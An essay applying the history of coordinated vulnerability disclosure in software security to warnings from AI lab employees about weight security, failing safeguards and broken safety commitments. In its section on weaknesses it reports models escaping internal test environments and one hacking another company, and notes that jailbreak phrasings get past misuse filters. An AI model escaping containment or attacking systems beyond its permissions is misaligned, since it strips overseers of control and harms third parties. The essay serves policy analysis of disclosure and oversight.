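# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a template for warnings from inside AI labs

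## How vulnerability disclosure works and what AI insiders know

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to the product's maker and publishing it only after a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a flaw-reporting system for AI, the computer security community developed the practice over about three decades. In the United States, civilian government agencies and federal IT contractors must now have a CVD policy.

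Staff at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can have similar knowledge. An engineer may learn that outsiders could copy the lab's most valuable files, or that a filter against dangerous requests does not work. If the engineer says nothing, the weakness remains. A detailed public warning might force the lab to act, but it might also show a thief where to try. Security specialists know this dilemma well. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of flaws since 1988. Its 2017 guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, warns that publicising a problem without offering a remedy can favour attackers until a remedy arrives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises the same worry about AI labs. It proposes that labs describe their defences against rogue staff mainly in confidence, to regulators,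 because a malicious employee could exploit the details.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that protections for AI whistleblowers could draw on "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity. It also says that a clear reporting process would have to guard against the loss of trade secrets and the misuse of disclosed information to compromise safety and security.

### One bug from discovery to installation

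CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), has nearly the same definition. More simply, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should prevent. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and CVD depends on that gap.

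A 2023 flaw in curl, a free program for moving data across networks, shows how disclosure usually works. Many developers include curl's code in their applications without advertising it. According to the curl project's advisory (2023), Jay Satiro reported the flaw on 30 September of that year. It was a heap overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the piece can hold. An overlong host name could trigger it when curl connected through a certain kind of proxy, an intermediary computer. Satiro was the finder, the person who discovers a vulnerability and reports it. The curl project was the vendor, which in this field means any organisation that makes the product and can repair it, even one that gives the product away.

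Reports to curl arrive through HackerOne, a website that keeps them visible only to the finder and a small security team. A team member acknowledges each report, then the team checks whether it is true. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, counted almost 600 reports in a little over six years and noted that only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities. Satiro's report described a real one, which the team rated as high severity. In *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), Stenberg called it the worst security problem found in curl in a long time.

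Satiro also wrote the patch, the change to the code that removes the flaw. Everyone who knew the details kept them secret during the embargo, the period between the private report and the announcement. Under curl's current policy, the team keeps only flaws of high or critical severity secret and asks people who find lesser ones to post them publicly at once. For severe flaws, developers work on the fix in a private copy of the code and publish the fix at most 48 hours before the release. This caution makes sense because anyone can read curl's code, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the fix.

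On 3 October the project told a few more people about the flaw by writing to a private mailing list for makers of open-source operating systems. People outside that group knew that a release was coming but not what the flaw was. A contributor to Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, planned for the release in a public entry in Red Hat's bug tracker. The entry gives the release's date and approximate hour and the flaw's severity rating, but doesn't describe the flaw.

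The repaired version came out on 11 October with a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and the remedy. In it, the curl project told users to upgrade or patch their older version, named the two proxy settings to avoid for anyone who could do neither, and credited Satiro. The case took eleven days, which is fast. By comparison, the curl project's advisory (2026) for a 2026 flaw records a report on 13 May and a release on 24 June, six weeks later.

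Even then, the fix protects only those who have installed it. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page, which tracks another curl flaw across versions of the Debian operating system, at one point listed the testing and development versions as fixed while the two stable releases, bookworm and trixie, remained vulnerable. Installing the fix is up to what CERT/CC calls deployers, the people and organisations that run the software.

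CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor receives reports from outside and publishes remedies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor investigates and fixes vulnerabilities internally. In CERT/CC's ideal version, the vendor tells the finder when to expect the patch, the finder may test it, and the two exchange drafts of their advisories and publish on the same day.

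Satiro's bug did not require a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes reports between finder and vendor, checks them and may publish them. Finders turn to a coordinator when a vendor does not answer, when the two sides disagree about whether the flaw is real or serious, or when the same flaw affects many vendors. Some finders reject coordinated disclosure and favour full disclosure, which means publishing every detail immediately, whether or not a fix exists.

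CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking: "What should I do with this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The case is over when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". Neither question is specific to software, which is one reason to think the method might also work for warnings from inside AI labs.

### What a lab has to protect

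Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and they hold its abilities. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). RAND also said that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that the weights themselves may reveal it.

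A lab that fixes the flaw a thief used to steal its model weights still cannot recall or repair the stolen copy. By contrast, when curl has a flaw, the project releases a new version and the old one gradually falls out of use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes deliberate releases of weights as similarly irreversible, and adds that the safeguards on such models are relatively easy to remove. A spy agency that keeps stolen weights to itself puts them in fewer hands than someone who posts them online, but the lab permanently loses control of them either way.

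A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a model, or stops the model from acting outside its permitted limits. Labs increasingly use several at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine a model trained to behave safely with filters on user inputs and model outputs, and further monitors. Most of these safeguards run on the lab's own servers, outside the model itself, so someone who runs a stolen copy elsewhere can leave out everything but the safety training.

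### Four kinds of weakness

*Poor weight security*, meaning weak measures against theft of the weights by outsiders or staff, is the weakness that helps a thief most directly. An insider (a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a lab) may know that too many people can read the files or that nobody checks the access logs. RAND noted that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to detect or prevent. That advantage disappears if nobody is watching. RAND grades security in levels because what counts as poor depends on the attacker. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service.

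CERT/CC distinguishes flaws in a product, which every copy shares, from flaws in one instance, a particular installation that someone has set up badly. Weak protection of weights is a flaw in an instance. The lab runs the system, so it can repair the flaw itself, and customers have nothing to install. CERT/CC observes that flaws in instances can also go through a CVD process, but that publishing them is less common. Unlike the curl advisory, which told users what to do, a public advisory about a lab's badly guarded servers would have no users to instruct and would mainly serve to put pressure on the lab.

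An insider may also know of *safeguards that fail against misuse*, for example that a certain way of phrasing a question gets past the filter on biological weapons. It is publicly known that such failures happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate, despite progress. The insider can add the particular method, or the lab's own figures on how often it works. Such a weakness is much like an ordinary software bug, since any user of the model might discover and exploit it, but the vendor may have no patch to ship. CERT/CC faced a similar problem when it published a note warning that all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning, are open to inputs crafted to fool them. It then found no obvious party to coordinate with, because the inventors of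 the method had not deployed anything and nobody had a list of everyone who had. CERT/CC concluded that the usual assumption that the vendor is best placed to make the repair may not suit at least some problems in AI. *FLARE-AI* likewise finds that the existing channels lack precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning.

*Poor monitoring or containment of models under test* concerns models that the public has not seen, which labs test internally in closed computing environments. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports escapes from internal testing at Anthropic as well. Unlike the two weaknesses above, this is one the model itself can exploit, so harm can occur even if no outsider learns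 of the gap, and keeping the gap secret offers less protection.

The remaining kind is *a lab breaking its own published safety commitments*. Labs publish these commitments under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". RAND describes them as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the lab undertakes to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, in which the company tracks three dangerous capabilities (weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy) and promises to publish information about a model's risk classification while limiting details that might help an attacker. An insider might know that the lab skipped a test it had promised, or released a model before the required protections were ready. A broken promise is not in itself a vulnerability,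 because nobody can write an exploit for it. But if the promise concerned security, the breach may also be a vulnerability, and an insider who reports the breach would then reveal part of the vulnerability.

### How an insider differs from a bug finder

AI labs already take part in CVD as finders. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, privately at first and by default with no fixed deadline. The policy doesn't cover an employee's warning about OpenAI's own security, and such an employee differs from an outside finder in at least three ways.

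An outsider can report a flaw to a vendor without any prior obligation to it, but an insider has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, which can cover a great deal. The person who reported the curl flaw of May 2026, for example, was an outsider who appears in the advisory only as "vegagent", a HackerOne account name. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by former OpenAI employee Saunders, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger class of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Much of what an insider would want to report belongs to that larger class.

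A lab employee who gives a warning also gets a salary, and often a large holding of shares, from the organisation they are criticising. By contrast, curl pays people who report vulnerabilities nothing, and where bounties exist, they are a single payment per bug. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

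The largest difference may be in what finders and insiders know. Satiro could point to a fault in particular lines of code, and the curl team could run the code and see it. Insiders often know of more diffuse problems, such as a security team without the authority to refuse a request, or a review that everyone signs without reading. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about "the adequacy of their protective measures", which is a judgement about a whole organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that organisational weaknesses matter to attackers as well. It examines the theft of a lab's technical know-how, which is harder to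 protect than weights. The experts consulted for it rated weaknesses in the defender's personnel and processes as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. A finder can prove that a bug exists by attaching a few lines of code to a report, but someone who reports that a lab neglects its access reviews may have only meetings, messages and months of observation to offer, and no single patch would fix the problem.

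## The argument over full and coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a vulnerability usually told the vendor quietly and waited. CERT/CC published the details of a reported vulnerability only once a fix existed. The security specialist Bruce Schneier recalled in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who planned to publish, and researchers who announced a flaw could face a smear campaign even if they left out the details.

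Bugtraq, a public mailing list that began in 1993, gave frustrated finders another place to report flaws. Anyone could read its posts, which explained how vulnerabilities worked and often included an exploit. Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that ran the list, put less weight on slow vendors than Schneier did. In his 1999 article *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, he presented Bugtraq mainly as an alternative to closed mailing lists on which supposed experts kept the details to themselves. He also doubted that private reports stayed private. Attackers had sometimes held an exploit for months before an honest finder told the vendor. In other cases an exploit surfaced between the report and the patch, through a leak or through rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently. Administrators who knew about a flaw could at least take precautions while they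 waited for a patch.

Rauch believed that open discussion was already improving software. In his view, programmers had learned so much about buffer overruns, the same kind of error as the 2023 curl flaw, that new exploits for them had fallen from about ten a week to very few. His optimism was premature, since two of the most damaging attacks of the next four years, Code Red and Slammer, relied on buffer overruns. Full disclosure was also less absolute in practice than its name suggests, because Bugtraq encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting, and many did.

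### Culp's complaint and Schneier's reply

In October 2001, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, by Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, condemned the publishing of exploits. It followed a year of destructive worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer across a network. Culp named Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. All five used vulnerabilities that someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting. Some, Culp said, even contained the published code and file names.

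Culp accepted that software would always have flaws and that security specialists should discuss them, but objected to publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting them. An administrator can install a patch without knowing how the exploit works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Culp also did not think that publishing the instructions frightened users into installing patches. Vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. Culp did not expect withholding the instructions to end worms, because some worm authors were clever, but did expect it to make worms harder for novices to write.

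Schneier replied in November that a vulnerability becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it, and that the danger jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled attackers can run. A patch reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, because many machines never receive the patch. Schneier used the term "window of exposure" for the area under a graph of danger over time. Both camps wanted to make that area small. Culp hoped to keep the danger low by limiting what attackers know, while Schneier hoped to shorten it by forcing vendors to fix flaws sooner. Schneier thought that about eight years of full disclosure had shown that his approach worked, since an industry that used to belittle vulnerabilities now hurried to fix them.

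Culp and Schneier agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Culp wanted finders to work with the vendor and, once a patch was ready, to publish which products had the flaw, what damage it could do and how users could protect themselves. Schneier also wanted vendors to have advance notice, and considered it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. But he defended demonstration code, because vendors dismissed anything less as theoretical and because nobody could check a patch without it. They differed most over what to do when a vendor does nothing. Schneier wanted the finder to promise to publish in a few weeks, and then do so. In his essay, Culp set no deadline and gave no advice to a finder whose vendor never produces a patch.

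### Did the worms need the instructions?

eEye Digital Security, a security company, found the flaw that Code Red exploited in Microsoft's web server, IIS. According to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001), eEye told Microsoft in May 2001 and held back its findings until a patch was ready on 18 June. That day Microsoft (2001) issued a bulletin urging administrators to install the patch immediately. The worm appeared on 12 July. A week later a faster version infected more than 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours, as Moore, Shannon and Brown found in *Code-Red*, a study of its spread.

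Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation accused eEye of publishing too much. Marc Maiffret (2001) of eEye replied in an angry message to Bugtraq that Code Red was an almost identical copy of an earlier worm, which had attacked a different IIS flaw without any help from eEye. A programmer known as hsj had also published a working exploit for the new flaw that went well beyond eEye's advisory. Maiffret added that attackers needed neither the advisory nor the exploit, because they had tools to find the flaw by comparing the files in a Microsoft patch with the files it replaced.

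Maiffret had an interest in defending his company, and hsj's exploit weakens the wider case because, even if it clears eEye, it means that somebody had published a method of attack. Tim Toole, a network security administrator at Sandia National Laboratories who had helped find the earlier worm, told PCWorld that the worm's author seemed to have adapted it once the new flaw became public. If so, the attacker already had a method and needed only a new flaw to exploit, which Microsoft's own bulletin and patch might have revealed.

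The Slammer worm of January 2003 is better evidence for Culp. David Litchfield had found the flaw it exploited in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft released a patch in July 2002, and Litchfield demonstrated an exploit at the Black Hat security conference that August. In Threatpost's *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recalls that Microsoft had approved the talk, in which he warned that the next big worm could exploit the flaw. After Slammer appeared, Litchfield (2003) compared its code with his own and reported on Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template, down to the same memory addresses. Leyden (2003) reported in *The Register* that Litchfield still thought publishing such code did more good than harm.

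The Witty worm of 2004 shows how little time an attacker may need, even without published instructions for an attack. It exploited a flaw in security products made by the company ISS, which eEye had again reported privately. ISS released a repaired version on 9 March. On 18 March eEye published an advisory describing the flaw only in general terms, and according to USENIX's *Reflections on Witty*, the worm was spreading by the following evening. Its author either worked from the description and the patch or already knew of the flaw. Nimda, one of Culp's own examples, spread partly by email and also looked for back doors (hidden ways into a computer) that earlier worms had left open, according to CERT/CC (2001).

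Published code therefore made some attacks easier, and Slammer's author clearly copied it, but capable attackers did not need it. Culp's claim about novices holds up better than the suggestion that publishers had armed the enemy. Capable attackers could often learn what they needed by studying the patches, which vendors had to give to everyone. An AI lab that repairs its own servers gives outsiders no patch to study, so silence may protect the lab better than it protected Microsoft.

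Culp was right that patches were already available. For several weeks after the July outbreak, Moore and colleagues tested ten thousand of the infected machines a day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. Although news outlets widely reported that Code Red would start spreading again on 1 August, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server.

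Probably no advisory, detailed or vague, would have reached those users, which weakens the claim that full disclosure lets people protect themselves. But it doesn't show that disclosure fails to get vendors to act, because the vendors had already produced their patches. A lab installs its own security repairs, so pressure on the lab alone may be enough.

### Fame and other motives

Some sceptics thought that finders published mainly to become famous. In his magazine column *Full Disclosure?* (2001), Jay Heiser complained that security professionals had discovered how much attention they could attract by publicising flaws in Windows. He cited Marcus Ranum, who had told the Black Hat conference in 2000 that people were looking for many vulnerabilities just so they could disclose them. Ranum thought this had produced large numbers of would-be hackers without improving security. Chris Wysopal,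 a researcher then better known as Weld Pond, replied that without full disclosure, worse attackers who could find or buy vulnerabilities themselves would replace the amateurs.

eEye also sold a product that protected IIS servers, and Smith pointed out that problems with IIS were good for its sales. Schneier conceded much of this, describing publication as a play for publicity, but added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad. That seems right about whether a report is true, but motives can affect which flaws people look for and how much detail they release. A finder who wants attention has a reason to release more than users need.

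Heiser concluded that neither side had done the economic research that might settle the matter, and guessed that full disclosure and total secrecy were both very costly and that the best policy lay somewhere between them. The charge of self-promotion fits AI lab employees less well than it fitted security companies. Kokotajlo, for example, stood to lose money by remaining free to criticise OpenAI.

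### Does secrecy remove the reason to repair?

In *Debating Full Disclosure* (January 2007), Schneier gave an economic explanation for why vendors used to leave vulnerabilities unfixed. Most of the harm from a vulnerability falls on users, so a self-interested vendor will treat it as a public relations problem, and a small one if nobody outside knows about it. Researchers at first sent vendors the details in private, and the vendors ignored them. Then researchers announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and vendors called the flaws theoretical. Schneier wrote that vendors started making repairs only when researchers published everything.

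Schneier's 2001 essay has an example of the middle stage. Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that restricts publishing ways around copy protection. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and customers could not tell who was right.

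CERT/CC, which worked with both finders and vendors, had seen the same frustration. Explaining its new disclosure policy, CERT/CC (2000) said that people who discovered vulnerabilities often felt they had no choice but to publish to coerce vendors into acting. This firsthand testimony carries some weight, but it doesn't measure how much faster vendors worked under pressure. Later researchers did measure the effect of deadlines.

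Schneier's claim that full disclosure is the only reason vendors routinely patch their products is too strong. The curl team fixed Satiro's bug quickly without being threatened. Vendors differ in how much they care about their users and in how much of the damage they bear themselves. An AI lab would bear some of the damage if a thief copied its weights. But Schneier's economic argument applies fully if the thief then uses the model to attack other people, or if a safeguard against misuse fails, because most of the harm then falls on people outside the lab.

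Pat Cahalan, a reader commenting on Schneier's 2007 essay, agreed with Ranum that disclosure had not made companies write secure software in the first place, but thought it did force them to fix each disclosed flaw. An insider who worries about a lab's whole approach to security would need more than fixes to individual flaws.

### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

While the argument continued, finders and coordinators wrote rules for a compromise. In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published one of the earliest sets, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). Vendors had been complaining that finders never gave them a chance, or citing an unwritten standard for how many days' notice they should get. The policy bound only its author, who invited others to use or change it.

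RFPolicy, as reproduced by the online learning platform ILIAS, lets a finder publish if the vendor goes five working days without any communication. If the vendor stays in touch and gives feasible reasons for delay, the policy encourages the finder to wait, so a vendor that kept answering could take much longer to fix the flaw. In October 2000, rain forest puppy announced *RFPolicy v2.0* and described the new version as less strict about time and stricter about communication. A University of Fribourg history of the disclosure debate quotes an assessment that the policy left it entirely to the finder to decide what to publish, including exploits.

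The same month, CERT/CC stopped waiting for a fix before publishing vulnerabilities. It would now publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, though it could publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, or later if the repair required changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It would warn vendors beforehand and include their side of any disagreement. It would not distribute exploits, because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped.

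Other critics thought CERT/CC's 45-day period was too long. Government Technology quoted Allan Paller, research director of a security training institute, as saying that "bad guys don't need 45 days." Schneier objected that paying subscribers got the information immediately, which created a privileged group. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days.

In February 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal tried to turn such house rules into a common standard through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. In their draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), they proposed that a vendor acknowledge a report within seven days and try to resolve the problem within thirty. A vendor that missed the second deadline would have to give specific reasons, and the finder should allow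 more time if the vendor was acting in good faith. Otherwise, the finder should bring in a coordinator and, as a last step, announce the vulnerability with the coordinator's help. Once a repair was available, the vendor could ask the finder to withhold details useful to attackers for up to thirty more days so that customers could install the repair. Much as Maiffret had argued, they also wrote that vendors should not assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit.

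The draft failed within months. In an email that December, Steve Christey (2002) explained that many of the IETF's security advisers had questioned whether a body for technical protocols should regulate human practices. Ten early reviewers had sent six hundred comments. Even the basic rule of thirty days' notice was controversial, because some researchers and administrators wanted less and some vendors wanted more.

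The draft called its process "responsible", which it defined neutrally as formal and repeatable, but in ordinary use the word was a moral judgement. Most vendors defined responsible disclosure as telling only the vendor about a flaw until it issued a patch. By that definition, a finder who published after the vendor had ignored the report for a year was irresponsible, and the term included no matching label for the vendor.

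By July 2010 relations between Microsoft and some researchers were poor. eWeek's *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues* describes a dispute over a Windows flaw that the researcher Tavis Ormandy had published. It also reports that a group calling itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective had published another. That month Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the word "responsible" with "coordinated". In a companion post, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that people understood the old term too subjectively. She quoted Wysopal, who had co-written the "responsible" draft eight years earlier and now found the word "too loaded".

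Microsoft changed the name more than the practice. It said the new approach was not a huge departure, and it still opposed publishing details before a patch and set no deadline after which a finder could publish anyway. It now accepted early publication, coordinated with the vendor, if attacks had begun. Moussouris chose that trigger because many independent observers can see an attack. The same trigger would work badly for stolen model weights, because by the time anyone sees the theft, the lab has already lost them.

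Still, the word "coordinated" let people who disagreed about full disclosure cooperate on a particular bug without first conceding that they had been irresponsible, and Microsoft explicitly invited supporters of full disclosure to keep contacting it. The word also describes something two parties do, so a vendor can fail at it as well as a finder. Wording matters in the same way for an employee who warns about an AI lab. If the lab's policy defines only internal reporting as responsible, anyone who goes further is irresponsible by definition, whatever the lab did with the report.

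### When going public is not a credible threat

Schneier approved of giving vendors a head start, but argued in 2007 that private reporting remained a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat." A vendor that cares only about its own costs will fix a flaw if the repair costs less than the bad publicity it expects otherwise. That expected cost depends on how damaging the story would be and how likely the finder is to publish it. If the vendor is sure the finder will stay silent, it expects to lose nothing, however damaging the story.

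A reader who signed as "nedu" objected that the arrangement could undermine itself. Once private reporting becomes normal, publishing everything, or threatening to, starts to look irresponsible, and a judge might then side with the vendor. Nedu suggested publishing anonymously from a country with fewer lawsuits. Staying anonymous would be harder for a lab employee, because only a few people may know the facts and the lab knows who they are.

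Insiders also face legal limits on what they may publish, but removing those limits would not make a threat to publish credible. An outsider who publishes a software flaw after a deadline puts users at risk, but also lets them take precautions. Publishing how to get at a lab's weights would help thieves without helping users protect themselves. Someone who reports the weakness because they fear a theft is therefore unlikely to publish it, and the lab's managers can work this out. In the 2001 essay, Schneier himself opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody can easily fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm. Weak weight security at a leading lab could easily meet that description.

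The employee could threaten something milder, such as saying publicly that the lab's security is poor without explaining how to defeat it. This threat is more believable, and it might be strong enough to sway a lab that depends on the trust of governments and large customers. But software vendors would dismiss warnings without details by calling the problem theoretical, and a lab could do the same while the proof stayed secret. To prevent that, the employee would need to show the details in confidence to someone outside the lab whom its managers could not ignore.

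## When publicity helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Culp and Schneier argued mainly about software that huge numbers of people ran. Programmers who work on such software often say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a sound system stays safe even when attackers know how it works. Military officers, taught the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships", hide whatever they can. An AI lab has something in common with both software companies and militaries because it offers a product to the public and guards a few extremely valuable files.

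Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried in a 2004 article to work out when each slogan is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of the article, he distinguished four cases based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. A disclosure can help attackers by pointing them to a vulnerability they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them to fix the vulnerability or by alerting more of them to it.

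| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Programmers who publish their code expect outside experts to help fix its flaws. They expect attackers to gain little, because attackers could have found the flaws anyway. A military base that revealed its booby traps would help the enemy avoid them without teaching its own soldiers anything. In Swire's example of information sharing, the FBI and the CIA each need what the other knows, but their targets would also benefit from it, so the agencies have to choose recipients carefully. Repeating facts already in the public domain does little for either side.

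Swire concluded that secrecy suits an organisation that can tell its defenders from everyone else and order them to improve the defences. Disclosure does more good when many outsiders run the system and nobody can give them orders or reach only the friendly ones. The curl project, for example, has no list of the people who use its code, so it has to tell everyone. A lab knows who its engineers are and can instruct them, so in defending its own network it is much closer to a military base than to curl.

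### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire attributed the difference between the two traditions to how often an attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the model, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but one who survives will step around the pit next time and may tell friends where it is. The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on how often attackers come, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they share what they learn.

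Secrecy works badly for much of computer security on all three counts. An attacker can send thousands of probes at a firewall, a barrier that filters traffic into a network, at almost no cost and from anywhere in the world. Swire noted that the American military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Secrecy works even less well for mass-market software, because every copy is alike and a trick that works on one works on the rest. Swire compared hackers to video game players, who post the secrets of a new game online almost as soon as it comes out. Secrecy helps much more when a target is unlike any other and attackers can rarely approach it.

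Some defences stay hidden even under repeated attack. A burglar can walk past a concealed camera without learning that it is there, unlike a pit, which he discovers by falling in. Swire therefore thought surveillance should usually stay secret, even where firewalls and packaged software should not. He also suggested that defenders could make a repeated attack more like a first one by changing their defences, for example by replacing passwords.

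Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, interprets the programmers' slogan as advice to defenders to choose carefully which secrets they rely on, not as a claim that secrets are bad. A cryptographic key makes a good secret because its owner can use different keys in different places and replace one that leaks, whereas the design of a whole system makes a poor one because it is hard to change. By that test, a password leaked by staff is a small problem for a lab. If they leak the fact that nobody reviews access to the weights, that information stays useful to thieves until the lab changes how people work.

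Anyone trying to steal a lab's model weights can send its staff deceptive emails or test its outer firewall. Finding out who can read the weights, or whether anyone checks the logs, is harder, because an attacker generally has to get inside or recruit someone, and each attempt risks detection. Employees learn these things through their ordinary work. A detailed public warning would therefore give attackers the information that is hardest for outsiders to get, and a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

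### Aitel's objection

Swire sent his article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for people who find and publish vulnerabilities. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit. He objected in particular to Swire's example of a program that freezes permanently if a hacker touches the wrong part. Swire had written that a hacker with only one copy would find experimenting too risky.

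In a second post, Aitel wrote that the hacker never needs another copy, because someone who studies a program on their own computer controls it completely and can always return it to an earlier state. Swire replied that some software runs only on other people's machines, and that Aitel had conceded the main point anyway, since unlimited retries were exactly what set computers apart. Aitel answered that Swire was confusing two meanings of "attack": analysing a program for flaws, which researchers usually do at home and unobserved, and breaking into a particular computer on a network. He allowed that web applications were one of the few exceptions, because researchers have to study them on the owner's machine.

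Aitel was right about the example, but his distinction improves the model more than it damages it. It shows that where attackers make their attempts matters more than how many they make. If a lab has bought a commercial firewall, attackers can study their own copy for as long as they like, but they cannot do the same with the lab's list of who may read the weights. The lab's internal arrangements therefore resemble Aitel's exception, and secrecy protects them better than it protects curl. Barry Fitzgerald (2004) wrote in the same discussion that supporters of open software demand openness about programs that people distribute to others, but have never claimed a right to know the details of a private corporate network.

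Aitel also complained that Swire had measured nothing and had never defined "effective", a criticism that is harder to answer. In a friendlier review, *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack observed that the model ranks its factors only as high or low, and doubted that defenders can estimate how much attackers learn. If they guess too low, they make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard to make. Aitel had asked Swire whether he would know if someone had hacked him that day, or had stolen his chair. People notice a missing chair, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A lab that has seen no theft therefore can't be sure that no one has copied its secrets.

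### What disclosure costs the company

The 2004 model concerns what is best for everyone, but the people who decide whether to disclose have their own interests. In a follow-up, *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, Swire (2005) told the Full Disclosure list that an organisation judges, largely independently, whether disclosure helps or hurts security and whether it helps or hurts the organisation against its competitors. He found that open-source and commercial developers differ less than their slogans suggest. Open-source security experts hide some of their firewalls, and a company publishes a good deal about its products when large customers insist or when it wants a product to become a standard.

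A lab may keep quiet about weak security because publishing the route to the weights would help thieves, or because admitting the weakness at all might lose the lab a contract or embarrass it in front of a rival. Managers can sincerely give the first reason even when the second mainly drives their decision, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one does. The security reason looks much weaker if the lab also refuses to describe the problem in confidence to someone with no commercial stake in it.

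Swire saw the same conflict in thefts of personal data, where much of the harm falls on the people whose records leak and not on the company that lost them. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes his remedy. A company would notify individuals after a serious breach, especially if they could take steps to protect themselves. It would report lesser breaches to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which would gather data on them. Having to report would also give the company a reason to deal with the problem. Swire separated people who can act on a warning from those who are merely interested in the subject, and most of the public could not act on a warning about a lab's security.

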